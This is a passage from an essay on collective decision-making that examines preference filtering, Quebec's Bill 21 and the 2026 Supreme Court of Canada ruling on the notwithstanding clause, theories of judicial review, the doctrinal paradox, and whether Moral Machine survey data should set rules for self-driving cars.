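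Lewd might well be embarrassed to tell a public meeting that he wants Prude to suffer. But Prude would probably be happy to explain why nobody should read the book, because he thinks his reason is good. Public discussion puts more pressure on people who are ashamed of their motives than on those who sincerely want to control how others live. It also favours people who are good at inventing respectable reasons.

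### Where the standard for a filter comes from

Each of these filters needs a standard that the preferences do not supply. Dworkin's standard is equality and Harsanyi's is goodwill. Goodin looks for his in people's second thoughts, but someone still has to decide when a second thought should outrank a first. Prude can reasonably object that the group promised to count what people want and then ignored what he wanted most.

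If the group voted on whether to adopt Dworkin's filter, it would have to count the kind of preference that the filter excludes, because a preference about whose wishes should count is itself external. This is another form of the bootstrapping problem. Sen's proposal comes closest to avoiding it, because people withdraw their own meddling preferences and nobody else has to exclude them. But Lewd's freedom to read then depends on at least one of the two being tolerant enough to withdraw a meddling preference.

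If the group instead counts every preference, people can vote on how others live. Lewd loses his say over his own reading whenever enough people care about it, and in Sen's example, his and Prude's preferences alone are enough to conflict with that say. This method also needs an outside standard, because we can't derive from Prude's and Lewd's preferences that they should get equal weight, or that a man's wishes about someone else's reading should count the same as his wishes about his own. A defender of the unfiltered count therefore can't reject a filter just because its standard comes from outside the preferences.

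Prude has a better objection if the people applying the filter disagree about what it excludes, as they would with Nora. Somebody then has to decide. That could be a court, which Dworkin would trust with much of this work, or an AI developer who removes some public statements before others vote. Lewd will want a decision-maker who can overrule Prude, and Prude will want to know why that person's view of his preferences should count for more than his own.

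## Quebec's Bill 21: who decides which rights limit the majority?

Prude's question arises wherever a court can overrule an elected legislature. In Canada, judges can strike down a law that violates the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which became part of the constitution in 1982, but for some of those rights a legislature can declare that its law applies anyway. Quebec made such a declaration in 2019, when it banned some public employees from wearing religious symbols. On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada decided how much judges can still do after such a declaration.

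Quebec's National Assembly passed Bill 21, officially the Act respecting the laicity of the State, by 73 votes to 35. Section 6 bars public-school teachers, police officers, government lawyers and other listed officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Section 8 requires certain officials to work with their faces uncovered. People already in their jobs could keep wearing their symbols, but Inquisitr's *Canada's Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec's Bill 21* reports that one such teacher, Bouchera Chelbi, expects never to be promoted.

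Quebec used section 33 of the Charter, known as the notwithstanding clause. It lets a legislature override the rights in section 2 and sections 7 to 15, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality (Mach, 2026, *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*). An override lasts up to five years, and an ordinary majority can renew it. Canadian legislatures can't go more than five years without an election, so voters get a chance to replace the people who passed an override before it expires. The clause can't override the right to vote and stand for office, or minorities' right to schooling in English or French.

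Quebec put its declaration in the bill, before any court had ruled on the law, and also invoked a similar clause in its provincial charter. It renewed the override in 2024, and the next renewal is due in 2029.

### The dispute over the law

Luc and Salma are hypothetical Quebecers. Luc has a daughter in primary school and supports Bill 21. Salma has just qualified as a teacher and wears a hijab, so under Bill 21 no public school can hire her unless she takes it off at work.

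Luc's parents went to school when the Catholic Church ran most French-language education in Quebec, and he sees the secular state as something their generation won. He also thinks his daughter has rights in the matter. In *Quebec's Bill 21*, Rousso argues that pupils are a captive and impressionable audience, and that people who receive public services are entitled to an environment free from religious coercion. But Rousso doubts that this justifies a blanket ban, and finds the argument stronger for banning clothing that hides a teacher's face.

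Other defenders appeal to Quebec's right to decide for itself. Mathieu Lévesque, interim leader of the party that passed the law, called the ruling a victory for the Quebec nation and spoke of its collective rights, according to Droit-inc's *Loi 21 validée par la Cour suprême* (2026). Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, who leads another party, said he had feared for social peace if judges had struck down such a fundamental choice (Head Topics' *Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec Bill 21 but allows Charter declarations*).

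Salma objects that the law excludes her, because of how she practises her religion, from a job she can do well. The English Montreal School Board, which led the challenge, says in *Bill 21 in the Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) that the law stopped it from hiring qualified teachers, overwhelmingly Muslim women who wear the hijab. Canada's Catholic bishops also opposed the ban. According to The Dialog's *Canadian courts uphold Quebec religious symbol ban*, they accept that a parliamentary majority can restrict certain rights, but think this power gives its members a moral responsibility to protect minorities.

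Some secularists agree with her. The BC Humanist Association's *'Canadians rights at risk' with Bill 21 decision* argues that a government can't be neutral about religion if it decides which symbols are religious and bans them. The same page quotes Justice Sheilah Martin, one of the judges in the case, who rejected the argument that the ban respects religious freedom by conforming to the state's duty of neutrality. She contrasts someone who merely wears a symbol with a mayor who imposed Catholicism on people at public meetings. The wearer leaves everyone else free to wear their own symbol or none. Luc could reply that a seven-year-old doesn't see her teacher as just one more person with a religion. That is a fair point about young children, but it would apply much more to what a teacher says about religion than to what she wears.

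### What the Court decided

Seven Supreme Court of Canada judges heard *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, 2026 SCC 41, and wrote four sets of reasons. Six held that Quebec had validly used its power to override rights, according to the Court's staff summary. The seventh, Martin, agreed that Quebec had met the formal requirements, according to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Torys' account of the ruling. Most of Bill 21, including the ban on symbols, therefore stays in force.

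Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing also for Justices Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe, held that a legislature has to meet only formal requirements to use section 33. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes his view that the section leaves "the merits of the use of the notwithstanding clause" to legislatures. They don't need a pressing objective or an earlier court ruling to respond to. Justices Nicholas Kasirer, Andromache Karakatsanis and Michelle O'Bonsawin thought there must be some limits, and that a legislature could not use the section to extinguish a right permanently. Martin left this open. The legal scholar Leonid Sirota, in Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), counts a narrow majority against such limits, but according to Torys, the judges who took a position split three to three.

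The argument that came closest to defeating the ban was about sex equality, and Salma lost on it by one vote. Section 28 of the Charter begins "Notwithstanding anything in this Charter" and guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women. Martin, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin read this as forbidding any override that gives women less use of a right than men. They found that the ban falls most heavily on Muslim women, and would have struck down sections 6 and 8. Wagner, Côté, Rowe and Kasirer held that section 28 only guides the reading of other rights, so it can't invalidate a law that section 33 protects.

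The judges also disagreed about whether a court may declare that a law infringes Charter rights when an override is valid. Karakatsanis, Kasirer, Martin and O'Bonsawin held that it may, although the declaration wouldn't stop the law from applying. Wagner, Côté and Rowe thought this would draw courts into giving abstract advice. A four-to-three majority thus accepted the power to make a declaration, but a different four-to-three majority declined to make one about Bill 21.

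All seven judges agreed that section 8, which would have required members of the National Assembly to keep their faces uncovered, infringes the right to be elected and to serve under section 3 of the Charter. Legislatures can't use section 33 to override section 3, so that part of the law is void. A woman who wears a face-covering niqab can therefore sit in the legislature and vote on Bill 21 but can't teach in a public school.

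Like a doctor's diagnosis, a declaration would separate the two kinds of authority. It would give people a reason to believe that the law violates rights without ordering officials to stop applying it. Karakatsanis, in reasons Mach quotes, thought declarations could "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" about the rights their representatives have overridden. Lévesque regretted the possibility of declarations because he thought they would create confusion and cast doubt on the defence of Quebec's collective rights. Both expect voters to take judges' opinions seriously even when they aren't binding.

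### Waldron's case for leaving it to the legislature

Jeremy Waldron's article *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) is about strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law because it violates rights. He argues that a society should leave such decisions to its legislature if it meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, with a legislature elected by all adults.
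- Its courts also work reasonably well, and are not themselves representative bodies.
- Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights.
- They nevertheless disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron compares courts and legislatures by the quality of their decisions and by how fairly they treat people who disagree. He finds no clear winner on quality. Judges are insulated from popular anger, but they spend much of their time on texts and precedents, while legislators can discuss the moral question directly. On fairness, he thinks legislatures win easily. Luc and Salma can each vote for members of the National Assembly but not for Supreme Court judges. Anyone who questions why 73 legislators should decide what Salma wears also has to explain why four judges would be a better choice.

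Waldron points out that judges, like legislators, settle their disagreements by majority vote, however good the minority's reasoning. The dispute over section 28 ended this way. The real difference between courts and legislatures is therefore who gets to vote, so courts can't be defended, as they often are, by saying that rights shouldn't depend on a majority vote.

Waldron's opponents can answer that judges do more than count votes, because they have to hear both sides and give reasons. This is true, but legislators also debate and explain themselves. On Bill 21, the comparison favours the Court in one respect, because the government cut short the Assembly's debate to pass the law at a weekend sitting.

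It is harder to say whether Quebec meets Waldron's conditions. The party that passed Bill 21 had won 74 of 125 seats with about 37 per cent of the vote, and the BC Humanist Association's director complained that a party with such a result can override everyone's rights. Waldron would accept that elections are imperfect, and ask whether a court appointed by federal governments is closer to political equality. The condition about caring for rights is harder to assess. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks that by using section 33 immediately, the Assembly implicitly admitted that its law violated the Charter. Luc would deny this, because he thinks the law respects religious freedom, properly understood, and that judges might fail to see it.

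Waldron has similarly complained that section 33's wording makes a legislature appear to be setting rights aside when it may only disagree with judges about what those rights require. In 2006 he still classified Canada as having strong judicial review, because legislatures hardly ever used the section. Provinces have used it much more since 2018, so his classification no longer fits very well for the rights the section covers. His argument also doesn't count against declarations, which leave the final decision with the legislature.

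Waldron also doubts that a majority is tyrannical whenever it votes against what a minority claims as a right. The people who lose the vote may not be the people whose rights are in question. Most of the 35 members who voted against Bill 21 didn't wear religious symbols themselves. When people without a personal stake divide over a minority's rights, they may be disagreeing about justice and not just pursuing their own interests. Waldron thinks the danger of tyranny is greatest when the two groups are the same, with nearly everyone else voting against the minority whose rights are at stake.

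### Equal status as a condition of majority rule

Ronald Dworkin thought Waldron's argument started from the wrong idea of democracy. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), he argued that majority rule has no special claim on people unless the community treats each of them as an equal member. It must give them a part in collective decisions, show equal concern for their interests, and leave them free to decide for themselves what their lives are for. On this view, a vote that violates these conditions has no democratic authority, so democracy loses nothing when a court overrides it.

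On this view, Salma's complaint is about democracy as well as religion. If the law treats people who live as she does as unfit to represent the state, she isn't a full partner in the majority that passed it. Under Dworkin's theory, if a court was right to strike down the ban, there would be nothing to regret. He thought a society should choose whichever institutions are likely to protect the conditions of democracy best, so he did not claim that democracy always requires judicial review.

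Waldron replies that how a decision is made matters even when the result is good. If a king gave women the vote, his country would become more democratic, but its people would have had no part in the decision. And when citizens disagree about the conditions of democracy, someone has to settle that disagreement too. Luc thinks Bill 21 protects equal membership because every child encounters the same neutral state. Dworkin's test gives judges a question to ask, but Luc and Salma would answer it differently from each other, as the judges did.

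Waldron's reply seems right about self-government, but it may not matter much to Salma. She can accept that a ruling in her favour would leave Quebecers with somewhat less self-government, and think this a small loss compared with her own if the ban really does make her a second-class citizen.

### Protecting the process

The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely wanted judges to stay out of most arguments about values. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he compared them to referees, who intervene when a team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored. He argued that courts should protect the vote, political speech and access to office, because people in power have a reason to restrict them. Courts should also intervene when a majority repeatedly shuts a minority out of the bargaining that other groups use to protect themselves, if the majority does so out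 of hostility or a refusal to see what it has in common with the minority.

The unanimous ruling on section 8 is close to what Ely had in mind. Voters can elect a representative who wears a niqab, and a majority in the Assembly can't prevent her from doing her job. The Charter follows his principle only in part, because legislatures can't use section 33 to override the right to vote but can use it to override freedom of political speech. Ontario has used section 33 for a law restricting political advertising by groups other than parties and candidates. A government that can restrict its critics during a campaign can make the election a weaker check on its use of the override.

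Ely's second task for judges requires them to tell prejudice from honest disapproval. Burglars lose every vote on burglary, and nobody thinks judges should protect them. To decide whether Muslim women lost because of prejudice, a judge needs a view on whether there were good reasons for the ban, which revives the argument about values that Ely hoped to avoid. Dworkin's attempt to filter out external preferences faced the same problem.

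### Minorities that keep losing

Some groups lose repeatedly even though they can vote. Suppose 100 people vote on many issues, and each person is equally likely to take either side on each issue. Each person will be on the winning side about 54 per cent of the time. But if 15 people always want the opposite of the other 85, those 15 never win. Political theorists call such a group a persistent minority.

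Thomas Christiano, who defends majority rule on grounds of public equality, thinks such a group has a weaker duty to accept the results because its members have equal votes but almost no chance to shape the society they live in. Other voters who lose can expect to win on a different issue later, which is part of what makes losing tolerable.

Muslims make up about one in twenty Quebecers, and the province's new government has considered extending the ban to elementary school pupils, according to the BC Humanist Association. But Muslims don't lose on every issue, and their allies in this dispute include teachers' unions and Catholic bishops. Because Quebecers are still arguing about the law, Wells (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s dissenters on the law’s “terrible dilemma”*, doubts that it will last another decade. Salma has lost on religious dress in public jobs since 2019, but it is too early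 to say that she always will.

Luc can make a similar argument about himself. French-speaking Quebecers are a majority in their province but a minority in Canada, and they have reason to fear a national majority or court that doesn't share their history with the Church. For them, section 33 protects a minority. Wells notes that all three judges from Quebec upheld the ban, while three of the four from elsewhere would have struck it down.

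The school board belongs to another minority, English-speakers within Quebec. It argued that the ban interfered with their right to run their own schools, which section 33 can't override. According to L'Express' *Laïcité*, it lost because it hadn't shown that the ban harmed the linguistic or cultural interests that the right protects. Each of these minorities is outnumbered by a different population, so we can't choose between them by counting members and have to consider what each stands to lose. Luc's strongest claim is that Quebec should govern itself, and Salma's is that Quebec shouldn't use that power to close a profession to her.

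### Fallon's case for a second veto

Richard Fallon, an American legal scholar, answered Waldron in 2008 in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*. He accepted for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, but argued that judicial review can still be worthwhile if failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting one too much, because a law that violates rights then has to get past two institutions.

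Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 bills, of which 100 would violate someone's rights. It rejects 80 of the 100 and passes the other 20 along with the 900 harmless ones. A court that is worse than the legislature at spotting violations, catching only 70 per cent of them, would still strike down 14 of the 20 bad laws, leaving six. But if it also strikes down 10 per cent of the harmless laws by mistake, it removes 90 of them. Fallon's case depends on whether preventing one violation is worth losing about six harmless laws.

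The calculation assumes that the court makes different mistakes from the legislature. If judges share the prejudices of the people who passed a law, they will tend to miss the same violations. It also assumes that striking down a law doesn't violate anyone's rights. Waldron replies that there are often rights on both sides, as in American cases where courts struck down limits on working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Fallon recognises that his argument is weaker in such cases.

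Fallon's argument wouldn't apply to Bill 21 if Luc is right that his daughter has a claim to a teacher without religious symbols, because a court that wrongly struck down the ban would then violate her right. If Martin is right that merely seeing a symbol compels nobody, only Salma's side faces a serious loss, and the argument applies. The argument therefore can't help people decide who should settle the dispute until they have a view about how it should be settled.

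Fallon's argument also supports giving judges the power to issue a declaration rather than a final veto. A declaration would alert voters to a possible violation without overturning the ban if the judges were mistaken. But the ban would also remain if they were right, and Salma still couldn't teach.

### Are constitutional rights older preferences?

A court that enforces a constitution might answer Waldron that it only holds people to what they chose earlier. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1979 to explain precommitment, in which a person restricts his own future choices because he expects to choose badly. On this account, Canadians adopted the Charter in 1982 to restrain themselves in case they were later tempted to mistreat a minority. The limits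 on today's majority would then still come from preferences that people expressed when they were calm.

Waldron objects that Ulysses knows what he wants and fears a temporary madness, while a society that adopts a bill of rights is divided about what rights people have and remains divided afterwards. He compares such a society to Bridget, who hesitates for years between religious views, chooses one, and gives a friend the key to her theological library with orders never to return it. Later she has new doubts and asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he sides with the earlier Bridget in her argument with herself, and it is hard to call that protecting her autonomy.

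He adds that a rope holds Ulysses without anyone having to interpret what he meant, whereas judges must decide what a constitution forbids. Elster later gave up much of the analogy because he came to think that constitutions usually bind people other than those who write them.

Canada's history supports both objections. Governments negotiated the Charter in 1981 without putting it to a referendum, and Quebec's government refused to sign the agreement, so Luc can reasonably say he never agreed to be bound. The provisions that section 33 can't override also reflect who had bargaining power at the time. An early draft of section 28 made sex equality subject to override, and Wells describes how women's organisations campaigned across the country until politicians removed that wording.

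If the Charter is a record of what people agreed, this change looks like strong evidence for Salma. Macfarlane thinks it settles the matter. Wagner discussed the same history and found "no indication" that the campaigners wanted sex discrimination to have a higher constitutional status than other discrimination. He also thought the opposite reading would create a hierarchy of rights and make the Charter less coherent. Macfarlane answers that section 33 already creates a hierarchy, because it covers some rights and not others. His answer seems better on that point. But even if everyone accepted that old agreements bind new majorities, seven judges would still have had to vote on what the agreement meant.

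Section 33 is a kind of precommitment that a majority can undo. If the Assembly does nothing in 2029, the override lapses and the Charter right applies again. The default therefore favours Salma, and supporters of the ban have to win a vote every five years to keep it. This fits Waldron's objections better than a constitution that only a supermajority can change, though it offers little protection against a lasting majority.

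### When consistent judges make an inconsistent court

Waldron's remark that judges also vote raises a problem he didn't pursue. A court is supposed to give reasons for its result, but when judges decide by majority vote, the result may not match the reasons. Suppose the neighbours sue Ruth for breaking a courtyard agreement not to feed the cats, and three judges hear the case. She is liable if and only if the agreement was valid and she broke it.

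| Judge | Was the agreement valid? | Did Ruth break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent. But a majority thinks that the agreement was valid, a majority thinks that Ruth broke it, and a majority thinks that she isn't liable. She wins if the court votes on the result, but loses if it votes on each issue and applies the law to the answers. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in the 1980s, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

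In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered groups that have to judge at least two separate claims and the claim that both are true. They looked for an aggregation rule that meets four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's are complete and consistent.
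- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter who holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on what individuals think about that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.

Ruth's case shows why no rule meets all four conditions. Two of the three judges believe that the agreement was valid, two that she broke it, and two that she isn't liable. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these claims alike, because each has two supporters. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the agreement was invalid, that Ruth didn't break it, and that she is liable for breaking it, which is also a contradiction. A similar argument works for larger groups.

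The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns judgments rather than preferences. A group can still vote only on the issues and derive the result, which gives up systematicity because nobody's opinion on the result counts directly. Or it can vote only on the result and accept that the majority has no shared reasons for it. A litigant who loses under the second method may fairly ask for an explanation that the court as a whole can't give.

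### Is the refusal of a declaration an example?

The Bill 21 ruling only resembles the doctrinal paradox, in which a group's judgments are inconsistent although each member's are consistent. A majority held that courts may declare infringements, a majority found that the law infringes rights, and a majority declined to issue a declaration saying so. Martin was in all three majorities, so if the first two points were enough to require a declaration, her own votes would be inconsistent too.

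Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, reports that the judge saw no need for a declaration because she would have struck the provisions down under section 28. She would have made one if she hadn't found a breach of that section, so the vote on section 28 belongs in the comparison.

| Judges | Courts may declare an infringement | Found that Bill 21 infringes rights | Section 28 leaves the ban in force | Would make a declaration |
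|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, Côté, Rowe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kasirer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Martin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total in favour | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A "no" in the third column means only that Wagner, Côté and Rowe made no finding of infringement, because they thought the Court shouldn't rule on the question.

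On one principle, a court should make a declaration if it has the power to, the law infringes rights, and the law remains in force. Kasirer acted on this principle, and Martin accepted it when she said what she would otherwise have done. Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin went further and would have made a declaration even about provisions they wanted to strike down. Majorities therefore supported the principle and each of its three conditions, but not the declaration that follows from them. The Court's combined judgments were inconsistent even though each judge's own judgments were consistent.

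This is an example of the general problem that List and Pettit studied. In Kornhauser and Sager's version, all the judges use the same rule to get from the issues to the result, but here the judges disagreed about whether to make a declaration when a law is invalid anyway. If everyone had followed Martin's rule, only Kasirer would have voted for a declaration, and the gap between the issues and the result would have been even wider. If everyone had followed Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin's rule, Martin would have joined them and the declaration would have passed by four votes to three.

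The finding also depends on counting Martin's opinion about a power she didn't use. The Court counts it in its summary. Hartery doubts that the four-to-three vote on declarations is strictly a holding (a ruling that binds later courts), because he thinks only Kasirer directly addressed the question. If Martin's opinion doesn't count, there was no majority for the power to make declarations, and so no inconsistency.

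Martin could have treated her colleagues' decision on section 28 as settled and then asked what to do about a law that was going to stay in force. Justice Anthony Kennedy did something similar in the US Supreme Court in 1991, in *Arizona v. Fulminante*. The defendant had confessed to a fellow prisoner, a paid informant who offered to protect him from violence. Kennedy didn't think this offer made the confession coerced, but a majority did, and he accepted their view when he cast the deciding vote on whether the conviction could stand. Sirota finds Martin's choice puzzling. Martin may have thought that a judge should vote for the result she believes the law requires, as most judges do most of the time. But the outcome then depended on a choice of voting method, which the Charter doesn't prescribe, much as the fate of the 1956 school bill may have depended on the order of votes.

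Salma loses little in practice, because a declaration would not have let her teach, and anyone who reads the reasons can see that four of the seven judges found that the law infringes rights. But few voters will read the 500-plus pages, and her side could have made its case much more clearly in 2029 by saying "the Supreme Court declared that this law violates religious freedom."

The Court will return to the issue in March 2027, when it hears Saskatchewan's appeal over a law that requires parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns. Saskatchewan also used section 33, and Hartery describes declarations as the only real issue in that appeal. Nine judges will sit instead of seven. Martin has left the Court, and three of the nine have not yet given their views. If the others don't change their minds, the side that wins two of those three will have a majority.

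## The Moral Machine: should popular moral judgments set rules for self-driving cars?

Unlike the legislators, voters and judges in the earlier cases, the people who used the Moral Machine had no reason to think their answers would decide anything. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the website in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes that was bound to kill someone, and asked what the car should do. In 2017 some of these researchers, working with others, treated the answers as votes and built a system that could make such choices itself.

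### What people chose

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the results in Nature as *The Moral Machine experiment*. They had collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

In each dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, an athlete, a criminal and a dog. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was entirely random and the other 12 tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. The site also randomly varied which group was in the car's path, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

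The researchers then calculated how much each trait changed a character's chance of being spared. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If each choice was between sparing a young group and sparing an old one, people spared the young about 75 per cent of the time.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When the researchers ranked the characters individually, babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest, while criminals ranked below dogs.

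Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. Preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

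The sample was self-selected. Most users who gave their details were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 per cent were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, nearly all the preferences kept their direction and order. On average, older respondents also preferred to spare the young, so that preference did not simply reflect the sample's youth.

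### Turning answers into votes

Suppose Hanna, who is eight, and Otto, who is 75, are legally crossing a road when the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail. The car will kill Hanna if it stays on course and Otto if it swerves.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to let the Moral Machine's users decide what self-driving cars should do. It used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. The system describes each outcome as a list x of 23 numbers, which record details such as how many characters of each type are involved, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. It then learns a list of weights βᵢ for each voter i, so that the outcomes that voter chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. An outcome's score is βᵢ · x, the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight.

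A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged them in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

In a new dilemma, the car would choose whichever outcome has the highest score β̄ · x.

This method can overrule a majority. Suppose two of three voters score saving Hanna one point above saving Otto, and the third scores it three points below. Two would save Hanna, but the average difference is −1/3, so the car would save Otto. Like adding up members' scores for the 1956 school bill, the method raises the question of whether one person's points are comparable with another's. In this kind of model, people whose answers fit a consistent pattern also tend to get larger weights than people whose answers are erratic, and it isn't obvious why they should have more influence on the average.

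On the real data, the preference for the young is so strong that the car would almost certainly save Hanna.

With three or more outcomes, different voting rules can pick different winners, as William Riker stressed. But Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this problem disappears once the averaged model is in place. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because it gained support will accept the highest-scoring outcome. The theorem assumes that voters' rankings scatter at random around one shared set of scores. Riker's three blocs, each with a firm ranking of its own, violate this assumption. The system avoids cycles because the averaged model can't represent such blocs.

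Noothigattu and colleagues claimed that their system could arguably make "credible decisions" when every other option, including the law, has failed to settle the matter. They tested the averaging by comparing its choices with those of a fuller vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the models match what people think or that the choices are right. The researchers acknowledged that they had only about 14 answers per person, that users may have answered without much thought, and that gender and profession perhaps shouldn't affect who lives.

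*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that a co-author of the Nature paper had said the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues were open about the change in purpose, saying their work began when they realised that data collected to understand people could also be used to automate decisions. But nobody who clicked on an outcome in 2016 had agreed to that use, so the clicks can't have authorised anything in the way a vote or signed agreement might.

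### The German rule

Germany tried a different method, an ethics commission appointed by its transport minister. The chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's users did. Rule 9 forbids a car to choose between victims by their personal features, which a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

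Under Rule 9, a car can't favor Hanna for being a child, but the rule doesn't determine what the car should do instead. A manufacturer might program it to stay on course whenever each option would kill one person, in which case Hanna would die. If she and Otto had swapped places, the program would have killed Otto, and most of the Moral Machine's users would have approved of the result. The program's result differs from the majority's preference only when the younger person is in the car's path, but in those cases about three-quarters of users would think the car had killed the wrong person. Awad and colleagues warned of a "strong backlash" the first time a car sacrifices children.

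"The Moral Machine Experiment" says that policymakers who refuse to give children special protection would have to explain why, but it doesn't conclude that governments should do what the public wants. This leaves open what would justify adopting the rule the public prefers.

One answer is that elected institutions adopted the rule. The commission could only advise, but in August 2017 the federal government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 the German parliament put a similar ban into its law on autonomous vehicles. Germans elect that parliament, whereas the Moral Machine's users came from all over the world and had no standing to make rules for German roads. Adoption by elected institutions gives the rule authority in Germany, but only until a later majority repeals it.

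A second answer comes from Germany's constitution, which protects human dignity in an article that no majority can amend. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. The ruling doesn't clearly settle how a car should choose between Hanna and Otto. A car that compares their traits arguably treats them in a similar way, but the state would have killed the passengers to save others, whereas here one person will die whatever the car does.

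The best argument for the rule is probably that it protects people's equal status. If cars spare executives before homeless people, everyone who crosses a road has a public rank, and the homeless are near the bottom. Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny would have reason to object to that ranking, even if most people wanted it and the homeless had equal votes.

This argument is weaker for age, because everyone who is old was once young, whereas a homeless person may never become an executive. A rule that favours children could therefore benefit each person at one time and burden them at another. Otto has also lived 67 years longer than Hanna, which many people think gives her the stronger claim. A defender of Rule 9 has a reply with some force, though it probably wouldn't persuade Hanna's parents. The reply is that a person's claim to be saved doesn't shrink with age, and that governments which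 let cars sort people by one trait will find it hard to exclude the others.

### Is popular opinion evidence or a basis for compromise?

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a theory or principle and largely ignores who holds which view. A compromise solution applies a procedure to people's views to find a fair result. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence of what is morally true.

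It is usually clear how to handle other kinds of disagreement. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about the cinema. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, so they need a compromise. Moral disagreement could call for any of the three solutions. Rule 9 fits the description of a moral solution, and Robinson classes Noothigattu and colleagues' system as a compromise. Someone could also use the same data as evidence.

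The answers might count as evidence because individual mistakes may cancel out in a large group, as they do in the jury theorem if people judge independently and do better than chance. The broad agreement between countries on sparing humans and saving more lives fits this idea. But Robinson suggests that finding the correct moral theory may be more like finding the correct theory of physics. A popular vote on physics would produce inaccurate "folk physics", and a vote on morals might be just as inaccurate.

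The Moral Machine's own results give a more specific reason for doubt. Awad and colleagues found that respondents in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. It is implausible that inequality makes an executive's life worth more, so people's answers more likely reflect the society they live in. If so, a million more answers from the same society would add little evidence about what is right. This doesn't discredit every preference in the data, but the preference for sparing the young also varies with culture and is weaker in countries that emphasise respect for older people.

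Even if popular opinion is good evidence, a car shouldn't necessarily follow the majority. Robinson discusses a method that weighs each moral view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose the answers justify 75 per cent confidence that saving Hanna because of her age would be slightly better than ignoring age, by one unit of moral value. The other 25 per cent goes to the view that choosing by age is seriously wrong, and four units worse than ignoring age. The expected gain from choosing by age is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the car should ignore age. If choosing by age were only two units worse, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the car should save Hanna. There is no agreed way to compare such units between moral views, and the website's users gave no information about them.

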